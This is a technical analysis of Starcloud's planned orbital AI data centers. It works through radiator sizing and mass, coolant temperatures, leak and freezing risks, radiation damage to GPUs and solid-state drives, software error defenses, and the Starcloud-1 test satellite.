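The corrections increase the radiator area for a 200 kW satellite by about a fifth. Feilden and colleagues write that radiators need less than half the area of the solar array. Their own figures give 43% of a 740-square-meter array, but the corrected figure is 52%. In McKinsey's *The case for data centers in space*, Johnston says Starcloud-3's solar panels cover several tennis courts, not counting the radiator. By these calculations, the array would cover nearly three courts and the radiator about one and a half.

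Turning the panel edge-on to the Sun would remove the 123 watts of absorbed sunlight, which would raise the net output at 20°C to about 645 watts per square meter and reduce the area needed to 310 square meters. Turyshev argues that large satellites need to keep their radiators out of direct sunlight for this reason. In a dawn-dusk orbit, however, a panel that is edge-on to the Sun has to turn a face towards its direction of travel, which increases drag from the thin upper air, or towards Earth, which increases the infrared it absorbs, or partly towards both. The white paper's layout avoids most of the drag and lets one structure support both the array and the radiator, so the extra radiator area may be worth accepting.

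### How warm the coolant can be

The white paper's coolant is colder than current GPUs need. According to NVIDIA, coolant can enter a Rubin server at up to 45°C without reducing performance. The coolant leaves at about 55°C, so its average temperature is 50°C, compared with 20°C in the white paper. The next table shows what a warmer radiator would save, with both faces absorbing heat from Earth.

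| Average radiator temperature | Net output on the white paper's method | Corrected net output | Corrected area for 200 kW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20°C | 633 W/m² | 522 W/m² | 383 m² |
| 30°C | 744 W/m² | 633 W/m² | 316 m² |
| 40°C | 866 W/m² | 755 W/m² | 265 m² |
| 50°C | 1,000 W/m² | 889 W/m² | 225 m² |
| 60°C | 1,148 W/m² | 1,037 W/m² | 193 m² |
| 80°C | 1,485 W/m² | 1,374 W/m² | 146 m² |

Raising the radiator's temperature from 20 to 30°C offsets the white paper's entire error. If the panel's surface were about 5°C cooler than the liquid inside, a satellite with Rubin servers would need about 244 square meters of panel, less than the white paper's original figure. Turyshev's reference design requires a similar area. It needs 2,500 square meters of radiating surface for each megawatt that reaches the computers, or 500 for 200 kW, which a 250-square-meter panel provides if both faces can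 radiate.

Making the coolant even hotter would bring little benefit. Gaalema and colleagues estimate that a Rubin GPU could take coolant at up to 60°C before it had to slow down to avoid overheating. But hotter transistors leak more current and need a higher voltage to run stably. The group estimates that each token, the piece of text a language model produces at one step, takes 0.213 joules with 45°C coolant and 0.274 joules with 60°C coolant. Work that took 200 kW at 45°C would therefore take 257 kW at 60°C. If the radiator were at the coolant's temperature in both cases, its area would grow from 244 to 248 square meters, and the solar array would have to grow by 29%. The group extrapolated these energy figures from Nvidia's published 45°C operating point and says they need experimental checks.

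Warm coolant also makes cooling cheaper on Earth. NVIDIA says that with coolant at 45°C, data centers in many climates can release their heat through large outdoor coils, with little or no refrigeration. The white paper says chillers use 5% of a data center's electricity and counts this among the costs that orbit avoids, but Starcloud's competitors on the ground can now avoid much of that cost too.

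### Would a heat pump help?

A heat pump works like a refrigerator, using electricity to move heat from a cooler place to a warmer one. It would let the radiator run hot while the liquid at the chips stayed cool. Feilden and colleagues mention this option but write that a design can work without it.

The minimum electricity a heat pump needs to move each kilowatt of heat, in kilowatts, is the temperature difference divided by the colder temperature, both in kelvins. Raising heat from 20 to 60°C therefore takes at least 40 ÷ 293, or 0.136 kW. A heat pump with half the ideal efficiency would use 0.273 kW. This electricity also becomes heat, so the radiator would have to shed 1.273 kW for each kilowatt from the chips.

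By the white paper's figures, a radiator at 20°C needs 1.58 square meters per kilowatt of heat. A heat pump that raised the radiator to 60°C would cut that to 1.11 square meters, saving about half a square meter. But the solar array produces about 270 watts per square meter, so powering the heat pump would take another square meter of panels. Correcting the white paper's figure for Earth's heat raises the radiator saving to about 0.7 square meters, which is still less than the area of the added panels.

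The comparison is closer by weight. A radiator in one of Forethought's designs weighs 3.6 kg per square meter with its pipes and pumps, so the heat pump would save 1.7 to 2.5 kg of radiator per kilowatt. The extra solar panels needed to run it would weigh about 1.7 kg per kilowatt, even if they matched the best array in Turyshev's survey, which produces 165 watts per kilogram. That leaves less than a kilogram for the heat pump. Forethought concludes that a heat pump would not be worth the trouble. GPUs that accept 45°C coolant strengthen that conclusion because their radiators can run warm without a heat pump.

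### Starcloud's radiator and the space station's

Johnston says Starcloud's radiator has about a tenth of the mass and a hundredth of the cost, per watt shed, of those on the International Space Station. He gave these ratios in October 2025, according to TBPN Digest's *star cloud founder defends space based gpu compute* (2025), and again in the SpaceNews interview in spring 2026. By then, Starcloud had a design and a mock-up in testing.

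Converting the claim about mass into kilograms per kilowatt requires a figure for the station. Forethought gives about 13 watts per kilogram for the station's radiators, or 77 kg/kW. At the station's 70 kW capacity, as given by TBPN Digest, the radiators would weigh about 5.4 tonnes. One-tenth of the station's mass per kilowatt is 7.7 kg/kW. The table compares this with other designs, using the corrected heat balance for Forethought's two designs.

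| Radiator | Watts per kilogram | Mass per kilowatt | Mass for 200 kW |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Space Station | 13 | 77 kg/kW | 15.4 tonnes |
| Carbon-composite panels tested by NASA (estimate) | 90 | 11 kg/kW | 2.2 tonnes |
| Starcloud's claim | 130 | 7.7 kg/kW | 1.5 tonnes |
| Forethought's conservative design, at 20°C | 145 | 6.9 kg/kW | 1.4 tonnes |
| Forethought's lighter design, at 40°C | 315 | 3.2 kg/kW | 0.6 tonnes |

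Part of the tenfold improvement comes from running the radiator warmer. Forethought writes that the station's ammonia coolant leaves the radiators at about −40°C. A radiator at 20 to 40°C sheds 2.5 to 3.3 times as much heat per square meter, so Starcloud's panels would have to be only three or four times lighter per square meter than the station's. At 20°C, the claim implies panels weighing 4 to 5 kg per square meter, within the 2 to 10 kg that Turyshev considers representative.

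NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center has built carbon-composite radiators and tested them on the ground. Forethought estimates from those tests that a complete system could reach about 90 watts per kilogram. Starcloud's claim is about 45% higher, which seems achievable but goes beyond what the tests support.

Even if the claim is right, a radiator weighing 7.7 kg/kW may be too heavy for Starcloud-3. It would take up half the satellite's target mass of 3 tonnes. With the best solar array in Turyshev's survey, the two would weigh about 2.7 tonnes, leaving 300 kg for the servers, propulsion, structure and everything else. Starcloud would need a much lighter array, a lighter radiator than it has claimed, or both.

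The claim about cost is harder to assess because Johnston gave no price for either radiator. The station's radiators are also a weak comparison because NASA needed only a few, and for a crewed station. Forethought points out that the makers of ordinary satellites have had little commercial reason to develop better radiators.

The only evidence for Starcloud's radiator so far is the company's description. In the McKinsey interview, Johnston spoke as if Starcloud had already achieved the lower mass and cost, but he gave no measured weight or heat output. He told SpaceNews that the radiator would first fly on Starcloud-2, then eight months away, and called that flight a "technical proof point". The flight is now due in 2027. Each Starcloud-2 satellite produces 8 kW and would need roughly 10 to 15 square meters of panel. A successful flight could show that a panel of that size opens, holds its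 coolant and sheds the expected heat, but it would not test whether a panel of 250 to 380 square meters can open.

### Does cooling dominate the design?

Turyshev argues that cooling affects the design of the whole satellite. A large radiator makes the satellite wider, heavier and harder to turn, and exposes more surface to debris. The radiator's temperature depends on the chips, and its pumps need power from the array. He concludes that satellites supplying a megawatt will tend to weigh tens of kilograms per kilowatt, even on optimistic assumptions.

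Forethought considers cooling much more manageable. In its conservative scenario, the radiator makes up 13% of the satellite's mass and 4.5% of the total cost, including the chips. In its middle scenario, where the radiator is lighter and warmer, the shares fall to 8% and about 2%. Forethought finds that this is less than data centers on Earth spend on cooling over a similar period.

The two analyses agree more closely than their conclusions suggest. Before the correction for Earth's infrared, Forethought's radiators weigh 5.7 and 2.8 kg/kW. If these are 13% and 8% of the total mass, the satellites weigh about 44 and 35 kg/kW, which is within Turyshev's range of 34 to 59 kg/kW for a complete satellite. Cooling is a small share of the mass in Forethought's scenarios partly because the rest of the satellite is heavy. In a satellite that weighed only 15 kg/kW, the conservative 5.7 kg/kW radiator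 would make up 38% of the mass. Cooling therefore matters far more to Starcloud-3 than Forethought's percentages suggest.

Forethought also considers a pessimistic case in which the radiator makes up 60% of the satellite's mass, with no improvement on the station's design. It estimates that this would add over $8 billion to the cost of each gigawatt at a launch price of $250 per kilogram, $3.5 billion at $100 and $1.7 billion at $50. It puts cooling on Earth at about $3 billion per gigawatt. But the added costs in orbit correspond to only about 34 kg of extra mass per kilowatt. Radiators at the station's 77 kg/kW would roughly double those costs, unless they also ran much warmer than the station's.

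Whether cooling is cheaper in orbit depends on the launch price. By Forethought's figure, cooling 200 kW on Earth costs $600,000. Johnston told SpaceNews that Starcloud could compete with data centers on Earth once Starship cost less than about $500 per kilogram. At that price, launching a 1.5-tonne radiator would cost about $770,000, before the cost of building it. At $100 per kilogram, the launch would cost $154,000, so even a fairly expensive radiator could be cheaper than cooling on Earth. Forethought's main conclusion, that cooling is unlikely to be what stops orbital data centers, is reasonable at low launch prices but much less certain at about $500 per kilogram.

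### Leaks, freezing and worn coatings

A hole in a coolant pipe could disable the whole satellite. Turyshev treats punctures by debris and tiny meteoroids as random events, so the chance of getting through a mission without one is:

probability of no puncture = e^(−rate × area × time)

The puncture rate depends on the orbit and on how well the pipes are protected. If one puncture occurred each year for every 10,000 square meters of radiator, a 316-square-meter panel would have an 85% chance of lasting five years without one. In a constellation of 88,000 satellites, about 13,000 would have at least one puncture over those five years. If each panel had a single cooling loop, all 13,000 could stop working.

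Dividing each panel into ten separate loops would reduce the average loss from about 15% of the cooling capacity to under 2%. A satellite that lost one loop could keep running at lower power. The extra valves, sensors and pipes add weight, which Turyshev includes in his figure of 2 to 10 kg per square meter. Starcloud's low coolant pressure would slow a leak, but nobody could repair the hole or replace the lost liquid.

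Eclipses could also freeze the coolant. The GPUs would stop producing heat in every eclipse, although Feilden and colleagues describe the orbit's temperature as almost constant. A light radiator stores little heat, so with the pumps stopped, a panel weighing 3.6 kg per square meter would cool from 20°C to 0°C in about two minutes and could fall below −50°C by the end of the longest eclipse. NVIDIA's coolant for Rubin servers, which is three-quarters water and one-quarter propylene glycol, freezes at around −10°C. Starcloud would need a different liquid in the radiator or a way to keep the radiator warm, and the small battery would have to power any heaters or pumps. Repeated heating and cooling also strains the joints, which makes leaks more likely.

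Ultraviolet light and contamination also darken the white coating over time, so it absorbs more sunlight. If its absorptivity doubled from 0.09 to 0.18, a radiator at 20°C would shed 381 watts per square meter instead of 522, and Starcloud would need 37% more panel. At 50°C, the same darkening would require only 19% more, which is another reason to run the radiator warm.

The white paper gives the cooling system an expected life of 15 years, the same as the systems designed for the space station. Starcloud-3 needs to last only five years. But astronauts can replace parts on the station, so its record is little evidence of how long a radiator can work without repairs.

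### Merging the radiator with the solar array

Starcloud's design keeps the solar array, computers and radiator separate. Nvidia and SpaceX have chosen a similar arrangement for Kyber Galaxy, a 72-GPU computer for low Earth orbit that they announced on December 1, 2026. A liquid loop carries the computer's heat to radiators that unfold from the satellite, according to GeekRadar's *NVIDIA’s Kyber Galaxy fits 72 GPUs into a smaller box* (2026). Nvidia wants the computer, excluding the radiators and solar panels, to weigh a third as much as the equivalent rack on Earth, and aims for a launch in 2027.

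Gaalema and colleagues propose a satellite made of a grid of thin panels, each about 1.7 m square and supplying 1 kW. Each panel has solar cells on the sunny side, a radiator on the shaded side, and a small computer module between them. Because the radiator has the same area as the solar array, it can emit enough heat from one face at about 20 to 35°C.

The design needs no pumps. The back of each panel is a vapor chamber, a flat sealed box containing a little water at very low pressure. Water boils where the chips heat it, and the vapor spreads out and condenses on cooler parts of the panel. A fine mesh then draws the liquid back to the chips. In a rough analysis, the group estimated a temperature difference of about 5°C between the computer module and the radiator. Chips could then run near 40°C instead of 85 to 90°C and use less energy per token.

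The group estimates that a 16 MW satellite made of 16,000 panels would weigh 150 tonnes, or 9.4 kg/kW, which is less than two-thirds of Starcloud-3's target weight per kilowatt. The shared structure and short wiring contribute to this saving. A puncture would also disable only one small panel instead of a shared cooling loop.

But the design shifts much of the difficulty to the computers. A Rubin GPU can draw 1.8 kW, while even the largest panel the group considers, at 4 square meters, would supply only about 1.4 kW. The panels therefore need custom chips that use less power, and larger AI models have to be divided among hundreds of them.

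The panels are also unproven. Solar cells on the front would reach about 88°C at 600 km if they were fully insulated from the radiator, and this would reduce their output. The group's design lets some of that heat through, which cools the cells to about 70°C but warms the radiator to around 35°C. The thin vapor chambers also have to withstand outside air pressure before launch. The group suggests filling them with helium, which would escape through a valve during the ascent before a reservoir released the water. All this hardware would have to be developed from scratch, while Starcloud's separate radiator can cool servers similar to those Nvidia already makes for Earth.

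## Protecting chips from ionizing radiation: shielding and particle-beam tests

A modern AI chip can probably survive the radiation dose it would absorb during five years in Starcloud's orbit. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025) reports that one of the Google AI chips tested in a proton beam took 20 times that dose without permanent damage. Unnoticed errors in a chip's results and failures in the drives and power electronics around it are harder problems. Starcloud has also tested hardware in particle beams but has not published the results.

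### Where the particles come from

Earth's magnetic field traps protons and electrons in belts around the planet. The inner belt comes closest to the ground over the South Atlantic, where the field is weakest, and satellites in low orbits cross that region several times a day. The Sun adds bursts of protons and some heavier ions when it erupts. Cosmic rays, which are atomic nuclei from outside the solar system, arrive constantly and at much higher energies.

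Earth's magnetic field deflects many solar particles and cosmic rays near the equator but gives little protection near the poles, and Starcloud's satellites would pass close to both poles on every orbit. Error rates would therefore vary, rising above the yearly average over the South Atlantic and during solar storms.

Even a thin metal wall stops most electrons and the slower protons. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues estimate that a chip behind 10 mm of aluminum in a sun-synchronous low orbit would absorb about 150 rad a year, mostly from fast protons and cosmic rays. The estimate comes from standard software, not measurements in orbit. Their example satellites fly at 650 km, near the bottom of Starcloud's range. Trapped protons become more common with altitude, so a chip at 850 km would absorb more radiation behind the same wall.

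### How particles harm a chip

Total ionizing dose harms a chip by leaving electric charge in its insulating layers. As the charge builds up, transistors switch at the wrong voltage or leak current, and eventually the chip stops working.

A single-event effect begins when a particle crosses a transistor and releases a short pulse of charge, which can flip a stored bit or disturb a calculation. A flip in unused memory has no effect, but one in a model's stored numbers may cause silent data corruption, and one in the control circuits can crash the chip.

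The most dangerous single-event effect is latch-up, in which the pulse opens an unintended path between the power supply and ground. Current then flows until something cuts the power, and the heat can destroy the circuit. Latch-up persists only above a certain voltage, often higher than a GPU's core receives, so drives, voltage regulators and other parts running at higher voltages are more exposed. It would also be difficult to detect in a GPU, because an H100 can draw 700 watts, or about 700 amperes at one volt, and normal variation would hide an extra ampere in one part of the chip.

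Spacecraft designers have traditionally bought chips hardened against these effects, but such chips are slow. The main computer on NASA's Perseverance Mars rover runs at 200 MHz with 256 megabytes of memory, according to *Learning in Orbit* (Lupu, Grauer and colleagues, 2026). Johnston told McKinsey that hardened chips are at least 100 times less powerful than the best commercial ones. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (van Berkel, 2026) rules them out for affordable AI computing in orbit. Starcloud therefore has to protect commercial chips with shielding and software.

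### How much shielding a small satellite needs

Feilden and colleagues allow 1 kg of shielding per kilowatt of computing. One of their 40 MW containers would therefore need 40 tonnes of shielding, out of a maximum total mass of about 100 tonnes. Because shielding grows with surface area and computing with volume, doubling a container's length, width and height halves the shielding per kilowatt.

By the same rule, Starcloud's present plan would need more shielding per kilowatt, because its satellites are smaller. Starcloud-3's computers use a two-hundredth of the container's power, so at the container's packing density they would fill a two-hundredth of its volume. Shielding per kilowatt would then rise by the cube root of 200, or about 5.8 times, from the white paper's 1 kg/kW to 5.8 kg/kW. That is about 1.2 tonnes for a 200 kW satellite with a target mass of 3 tonnes. Scaling by total mass,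 from a 100-tonne container to a 3-tonne satellite with the same density and power per kilogram, gives a smaller increase of about 3.2 times (the cube root of 100 ÷ 3), but much of the satellite's mass is solar array and radiator, which don't need the shield.

Starcloud can avoid most of that increase by accepting a thinner shield. The white paper's container holds 300 racks in about half its volume, which fits a cylinder 8 m wide and 17 m long. Spread over that surface, 40 tonnes of aluminum would be 28 mm thick, nearly three times what Agüera y Arcas and colleagues assume. Starcloud-3's computers would fit into two racks with a combined surface of about 13 square meters. Covering them with 10 mm of aluminum takes:

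12.8 m² × 27 kg per m² ≈ 345 kg, or 1.7 kg/kW

This is an upper estimate for 10 mm, because the satellite's structure, cold plates and coolant also stop particles. It is still more than a tenth of the satellite's target mass, and the array and radiator may already use up nearly all of that target. At $500 per kilogram, launching the shield would cost about $172,000, or 44% of the $394,000 the satellite could save on electricity.

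Extra thickness also brings diminishing returns, because a proton's range rises faster than its energy. A shield of 10 mm of aluminum stops protons with energies of up to roughly 48 million electronvolts (MeV), about 18 mm stops them up to 67 MeV, and 28 mm stops them up to about 86 MeV. Many trapped protons and nearly all cosmic rays have more energy than that. Some also break up atoms in the shield and produce new particles. A shield can therefore greatly reduce the total dose while leaving many of the single-event effects.

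Thicker shields around only the weakest parts would save mass. Ten millimeters of aluminum around a small solid-state drive would weigh about 125 grams.

### Starcloud's tests in Knoxville and at Brookhaven

By March 2026, when Johnston spoke in Sequoia Capital's *Greetings, Earthlings*, Starcloud had completed two rounds of proton tests at a cyclotron in Knoxville, Tennessee, and one round of heavy-ion tests at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York. By the SpaceNews interview two months later, it had completed a third round of proton tests.

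Proton beams simulate particles from the trapped radiation belts and solar eruptions, while heavy-ion beams simulate cosmic rays and some solar particles, as LaBel (2017) explains in *why nasa and the space electronics community cares about*. A proton rarely releases enough charge to upset a circuit directly. Usually it has to hit a nucleus in the chip, producing fragments that cause the upset. A heavy ion leaves a dense trail of charge, which makes it much better at revealing latch-up.

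Johnston said that 24 hours in the beam can reproduce five years of exposure, and that the results guide Starcloud's choice of shielding and the software it uses to protect against flipped bits. When the interviewers asked what had surprised him, he called the findings "core IP" and gave no details. Starcloud has not published the doses, the number of chips, the error rates or whether any chip failed permanently. The company is doing the right kind of testing, but without these data outsiders cannot use the tests to judge how reliable its satellites will be.

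### Google's proton test

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues published results from proton-beam tests of Trillium and the ordinary server that controls it. Trillium is a TPU (tensor processing unit), Google's alternative to a GPU. A cyclotron at the University of California, Davis, produced the protons at 67 MeV. A large heatsink covered the top of the chip, so the group fired the beam from below, through the chassis, a smaller heatsink and the circuit board. These slowed the protons by varying amounts before they reached the silicon. The beam was 8 cm wide and covered both the processor and the stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside it.

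The chip ran three kinds of software in the beam. One wrote patterns to the memory and read them back, another tested the arithmetic circuits while using little memory, and the third ran a transformer, the type of model behind chatbots. The memory test recorded errors and continued, while the other two stopped at the first serious error. The group then calculated the average dose per error.

The table converts those results into rates in orbit using a dose of 150 rad a year. The last column is for 1,000 chips, or 1,000 servers for the two kinds of server crash.

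| Event | Average dose per event | Events per year, each | Events per day, 1,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent data corruption | 14.4–20 rad | 7.5–10.4 | 21–29 |
| Uncorrectable memory error | 44 rad | 3.4 | 9.3 |
| TPU crash | 5,000 rad | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| Server crash, processor | 450 rad | 0.33 | 0.9 |
| Server crash, main memory | 400 rad | 0.38 | 1.0 |

The TPU would crash about once every 33 years, but its server would crash about once every 17 months. Ordinary server parts could interrupt work far more often than the TPU.

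The test also measured the effects of total radiation dose. The memory began to behave irregularly after 2,000 rad, nearly three times the 750 rad expected over five years in orbit. Everything else kept working up to 15,000 rad, the highest dose tested.

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues conclude that the silent errors are probably acceptable for inference. At one request per second, a chip would corrupt about one request in 3 million. But the risk grows with the number of chips and the length of the job. A task that kept eight chips busy for an hour would have about a 0.8% chance of at least one silent error. Such long tasks matter to Starcloud because it hopes to sell computing for code generation and business agents.

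Training is even more exposed. In a run on 1,000 chips, a silent error would occur about once an hour, and because the chips constantly share their results, one wrong number can reach all of them. The group says the effect on training needs more study. Feilden and colleagues were more confident in 2024, writing that logic chips are resilient, especially in AI training. Google's test supports that claim for permanent damage but is evidence against it for silent errors, because the processor's logic and on-chip memory were the parts most sensitive to single particles.

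### How far the results apply to an H100

The table gives only a rough idea of how an H100 would behave. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory and a Trillium chip has 32, so if errors scaled with memory capacity, the H100 would have 2.5 times as many uncorrectable errors. The two chips also use different circuits and may protect different parts with error correction.

Error rates also depend on the manufacturing process. In measurements cited by *Where Linux Breaks Under Radiation* (2025), memory cells made with a 16-nanometer process had about a tenth of the error rate per bit of older 40-nanometer cells. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues write that this improvement does not continue beyond the 5-nanometer generation. Starcloud wants to fly each new generation of Nvidia chips, so it will have to repeat its tests for each one. Beam time is scarce, and waits of 6 to 12 months were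 common, according to the National Academies' *Testing at the Speed of Light* (2018).

A proton test reveals little about rare, destructive failures. The National Academies rate a beam of up to 50 MeV as ineffective for finding them, and Google's beam was not much stronger when it reached the chip. Google reports no heavy-ion test. Its results show no destructive latch-up, but this is only mildly reassuring because the beam lacked the cosmic rays most likely to cause it.

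Sample size also limits the results. The memory-error rate is based on 203 errors, enough for a fairly precise average. Crashes were much rarer: even 15,000 rad would produce only about three crashes, so the true crash rate could easily be half or twice the published rate.

Johnston told Sequoia Capital that because chips are among the largest costs, they must not fail more often in space than on Earth. By the arithmetic above, Starcloud would need about 300 five-year exposures without a failure, or 225,000 rad in total, to be 95% confident that protons would destroy fewer than 1% of its chips in five years. If each H100 could take 15,000 rad, like Google's chip, 15 of them would be enough. That would be expensive but feasible for a company that has raised hundreds of millions of dollars. Starcloud would need a separate test for heavy ions.

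### Drives may fail before the GPU

The drives that store a GPU's models are more fragile than the GPU itself, which is useless if it cannot load a model. Feilden and colleagues named storage and power delivery as sensitive parts in 2024. In March 2026, after Starcloud-1 had been in orbit for some months, Johnston said that both might need more attention.

NASA's tests of commercial solid-state drives give reasons for concern. Wilcox, Wood and colleagues (2024), in *Solid State Drive Radiation Assurance With Active Testing*, exposed the drives to particle beams while reading and writing data. With 200 MeV protons, a Micron drive failed permanently after an average of 22 billion protons per square centimeter, and a Western Digital drive after 14 billion. Both drives also had failures that could be fixed by switching the power off and on, though the Western Digital drive needed intervention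 less often.

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues equate 1 rad with about 7.9 million protons per square centimeter in their beam, so 150 rad a year would be roughly 1.2 billion protons per square centimeter. At that rate, the chance of permanent failure in five years would be 23% for the Micron drive and 34% for the Western Digital drive. These estimates could be wrong by a factor of two or more, because protons in orbit have many different energies and NASA's faster protons each deposit less dose than Google's.

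A separate test produced similar results. The Aerospace Corporation, a US non-profit that advises the government on space, exposed seven drives of four models to 202 MeV protons in 2022. Lupu and colleagues report that the corporation's preferred model, made by Western Digital, should need about one power cycle every two years at an altitude of 500 km and suffer 0.05 destructive failures a year. That failure rate implies a 22% chance of losing the drive over five years. One drive from another maker failed during irradiation.

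Spare drives weigh only tens of grams. If each drive had a 25% chance of failing in five years and the failures were independent, a satellite with copies of its data on three drives would lose all three in under 2% of cases. It would still need a way to detect a failed drive and switch to another on its own.

Wilcox and colleagues also found that the usual test methods can miss these faults. Unpowered drives still worked normally after 43 billion protons per square centimeter, although drives in use had failed after an average of half that or less. In a total-dose test with gamma rays, one Swissbit drive kept reading and writing until about 55,000 rad. The group stopped a second test at 30,000 rad to examine a drive that seemed to be working, and it would not switch on again. When they added regular power cycles, another sample failed at 16,000 rad. An Exascend drive lasted to 23,000 rad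 in continuous use but only 7,000 rad with power cycles.

This matters for Starcloud because its GPUs would lose power about 1,370 times a year at 600 km, and the drives might lose it with them. Even 7,000 rad is over nine times the expected five-year dose behind 10 mm of aluminum, so total dose alone should not make the drives fail. The margin would shrink with a thinner shield or a higher orbit. Keeping the drives on the small battery would avoid the power cycles, but it would also leave them running, which makes single particles more likely to harm them. Wilcox and colleagues note this conflict, since the drives they tested withstood total dose best when never switched off but withstood single-event effects best when left off.

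The heavy-ion results were no better. All four drive models the group tested at Brookhaven suffered unrecoverable errors, some caused by ions that release no more charge than the fragments of a proton collision can. The drives' built-in error correction did not prevent this, because the failures mostly affected the operation of the whole drive rather than individual stored bits.

There is less public evidence on power electronics. A single particle can burn out a transistor that switches high voltages, and engineers usually run these transistors well below their rated voltage to reduce the risk. The regulators between Starcloud's solar panels and its GPUs would need that margin, especially if the company chose a high voltage to save on wiring.

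### Does a wrong number matter to an AI model?

Johnston argues that most flipped bits are harmless to AI. He told Sequoia Capital that a chatbot asked twice for a poem about space will write two different poems of equal quality, and he thinks a flipped bit usually just produces another version.

This is partly true, because a model's output depends on billions of numbers, and a small change to one often makes no visible difference. But answers normally vary because the model chooses among likely words, and the errors from a flipped bit aren't limited to those words. A flipped bit can turn a small number into an enormous one, or damage a stored value that the model will use for every later request. The code and business tasks that Starcloud wants to sell also often have a single right answer, unlike a poem.

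*Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator on a Zynq UltraScale+* (Memon, Graczyk and colleagues, 2026) describes a lasting error in a small image classifier running on a reprogrammable chip in a proton beam. In one batch of 100 images, the classifier labeled the first 61 correctly and the remaining 39 as birds, although the test images included no birds. The answers arrived at their normal speed, and the system log, memory test and power readings showed nothing unusual. The fault lasted until the chip's scheduled reload at the end of the batch.

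The tested chip was much simpler than an H100 and its main memory had no error correction, so the test cannot be used to predict how often this would happen to Starcloud. But it weakens Johnston's argument by showing that one fault can spoil a long series of answers, and that an operator who checks only whether a server is running could miss the fault.

### Software defenses and their cost

**Error-correcting memory** stores extra bits with the data. A common scheme adds 8 check bits to every 64 data bits, enough to correct one flipped bit and detect two. This takes 12.5% more memory and very little computing time. In Google's uncorrectable errors, the memory detected damage but could not repair it, so the program had to stop. This protection covers only stored data. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues saw wrong results when the memory had reported no error, so they attributed most silent errors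 to the processor's logic and on-chip memory.

**Restarts** deal with crashes and detected errors. Memon and colleagues saw seven interruptions during beam testing. Restarting the program fixed two, four needed a reboot or reset of the board, and one needed a power cycle. A satellite has to work through the same steps automatically. At Google's rates, a Starcloud-3 with 120 chips and one server for every four chips would have about 1.2 such interruptions a day. If each stopped the whole satellite for five minutes, the satellite would lose 0.4% of its computing time, a tenth of what it would lose to eclipses at 600 km. The loss would be smaller if only the affected chips had to restart.

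**Checkpoints** are saved copies of a job's progress. Saving too often wastes time, but saving too rarely means repeating more work after a failure. A standard approximation for the best interval is:

interval = √(2 × time to save × average time between failures)

If saving a checkpoint took one minute, a job using all 120 chips should save about every 49 minutes and would lose about 4% of its time to saving and repeated work. With 1,000 chips, failures would come every 2.4 hours, so the job would have to save every 17 minutes and would lose about 12%. Short inference requests hardly need checkpoints, since a crash loses only the requests in progress. Long conversations and agent tasks need them more because they build up information that the model uses later. *AI Infrastructure in Space* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats recovering that information as a central problem for AI services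 in orbit, alongside returning to an earlier software version when an update goes wrong.

Checkpoints do not help with an undetected error. The wrong number goes into the saved copy, and restarting from that copy brings it back.

Running a job twice and comparing the results detects most silent errors, and a third run shows which result was right. But two runs halve the satellite's useful output, which would raise the mass per kilowatt of useful computing from 15 kg to 30 kg, and three runs would raise it to 45 kg. Starcloud could hardly afford this for ordinary customers, and an error rate of one in 3 million short requests would not justify it. It might make sense for a few high-priced government jobs.

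Checks that need less computing catch fewer kinds of error. Most of an AI model's work is multiplying large tables of numbers, and a program can separately calculate what each row and column of the answer should add up to. If the actual totals differ, there was an error. For large tables this adds only a few percent to the work, but rounding hides small errors, and the method does not protect other kinds of calculation. An operator can also send the model a question with a known answer at regular intervals. A one-second test every 100 seconds would take 1% of computing time and would probably have caught a fault like the stuck classifier.

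Reloading the model from a verified copy clears errors in its stored numbers. During the eclipse season, Starcloud's satellites would reload it every orbit anyway, when their GPUs restarted. For the other nine months they could run without interruption, so a damaged number could stay in memory throughout. A scheduled five-minute reload once a day would use about 0.35% of computing time.

The copy on the drive also needs protection. Lupu and colleagues used the ZFS file system on a small satellite with an Nvidia processor. ZFS stores a checksum, a short number calculated from the contents, with every block of data, so it can detect a damaged block and replace it from a second copy. The team kept two copies of the critical system files.

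At Google's error rates, the less demanding measures would together take up a few percent of the computing time of a satellite doing inference. That loss is acceptable, but the measures would miss some silent errors. Catching nearly all of them would reduce the satellite's output by half or more.

### Nvidia's module for space

Better-protected hardware would reduce the need for these measures. Nvidia announced its Space-1 Vera Rubin Module on March 16, 2026, and named Starcloud among the companies using its products in space. The Vera Rubin chip at the module's center combines two Rubin GPUs with one Vera processor, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia previews Vera Rubin Space-1 Module for orbital data centers* (2026). The module also includes a networking chip and an Ethernet switch.

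Johnston told SpaceNews that the module is "optimized for mass, thermal and radiation" and that Starcloud is working on it with Nvidia's team for rugged hardware. NVIDIA (2026) announced the module as a product for places where size, weight and power are limited. SiliconANGLE noted that the company had shared little about the hardware. Mobility Engineering's *NVIDIA's Space 1 Vera Rubin Brings Data Center Computing to Orbit* quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying at the launch that "Thor is radiation approved", but Thor is a different, smaller processor.

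Nvidia could protect the module with stronger error correction, more sensitive current monitors or tougher voltage regulators, among other methods. Redesigning the GPU's own circuits would be far more expensive, and the space market is still tiny compared with the one on Earth. If the module uses standard Rubin silicon, its rate of silent errors would depend mostly on a chip designed for use on the ground. Publishing the module's dose limit and its error rates in both proton and heavy-ion beams would show how much of the problem Nvidia has solved.

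## What Starcloud-1 did in orbit

Starcloud-1, the only satellite the company has flown, ran AI models on an Nvidia H100 and was still transmitting a year after launch. The flight showed that an ordinary data-center GPU can work in low Earth orbit, at least for some months. But it tested little of the design behind Starcloud's cost claims, because the satellite did not fly in a dawn-dusk orbit or carry a large radiator, and could not run its computer continuously.

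### The satellite and its five GPUs

A SpaceX Falcon 9 launched Starcloud-1 from Florida at 05:09 UTC on November 2, 2025, and released it 74 minutes later. Spaceflight Now (2025) reported that the 60 kg satellite is roughly the size of a small refrigerator. Starcloud designed, built and launched it in 21 months with $3 million in funding, according to a company press release carried by VCAonline.

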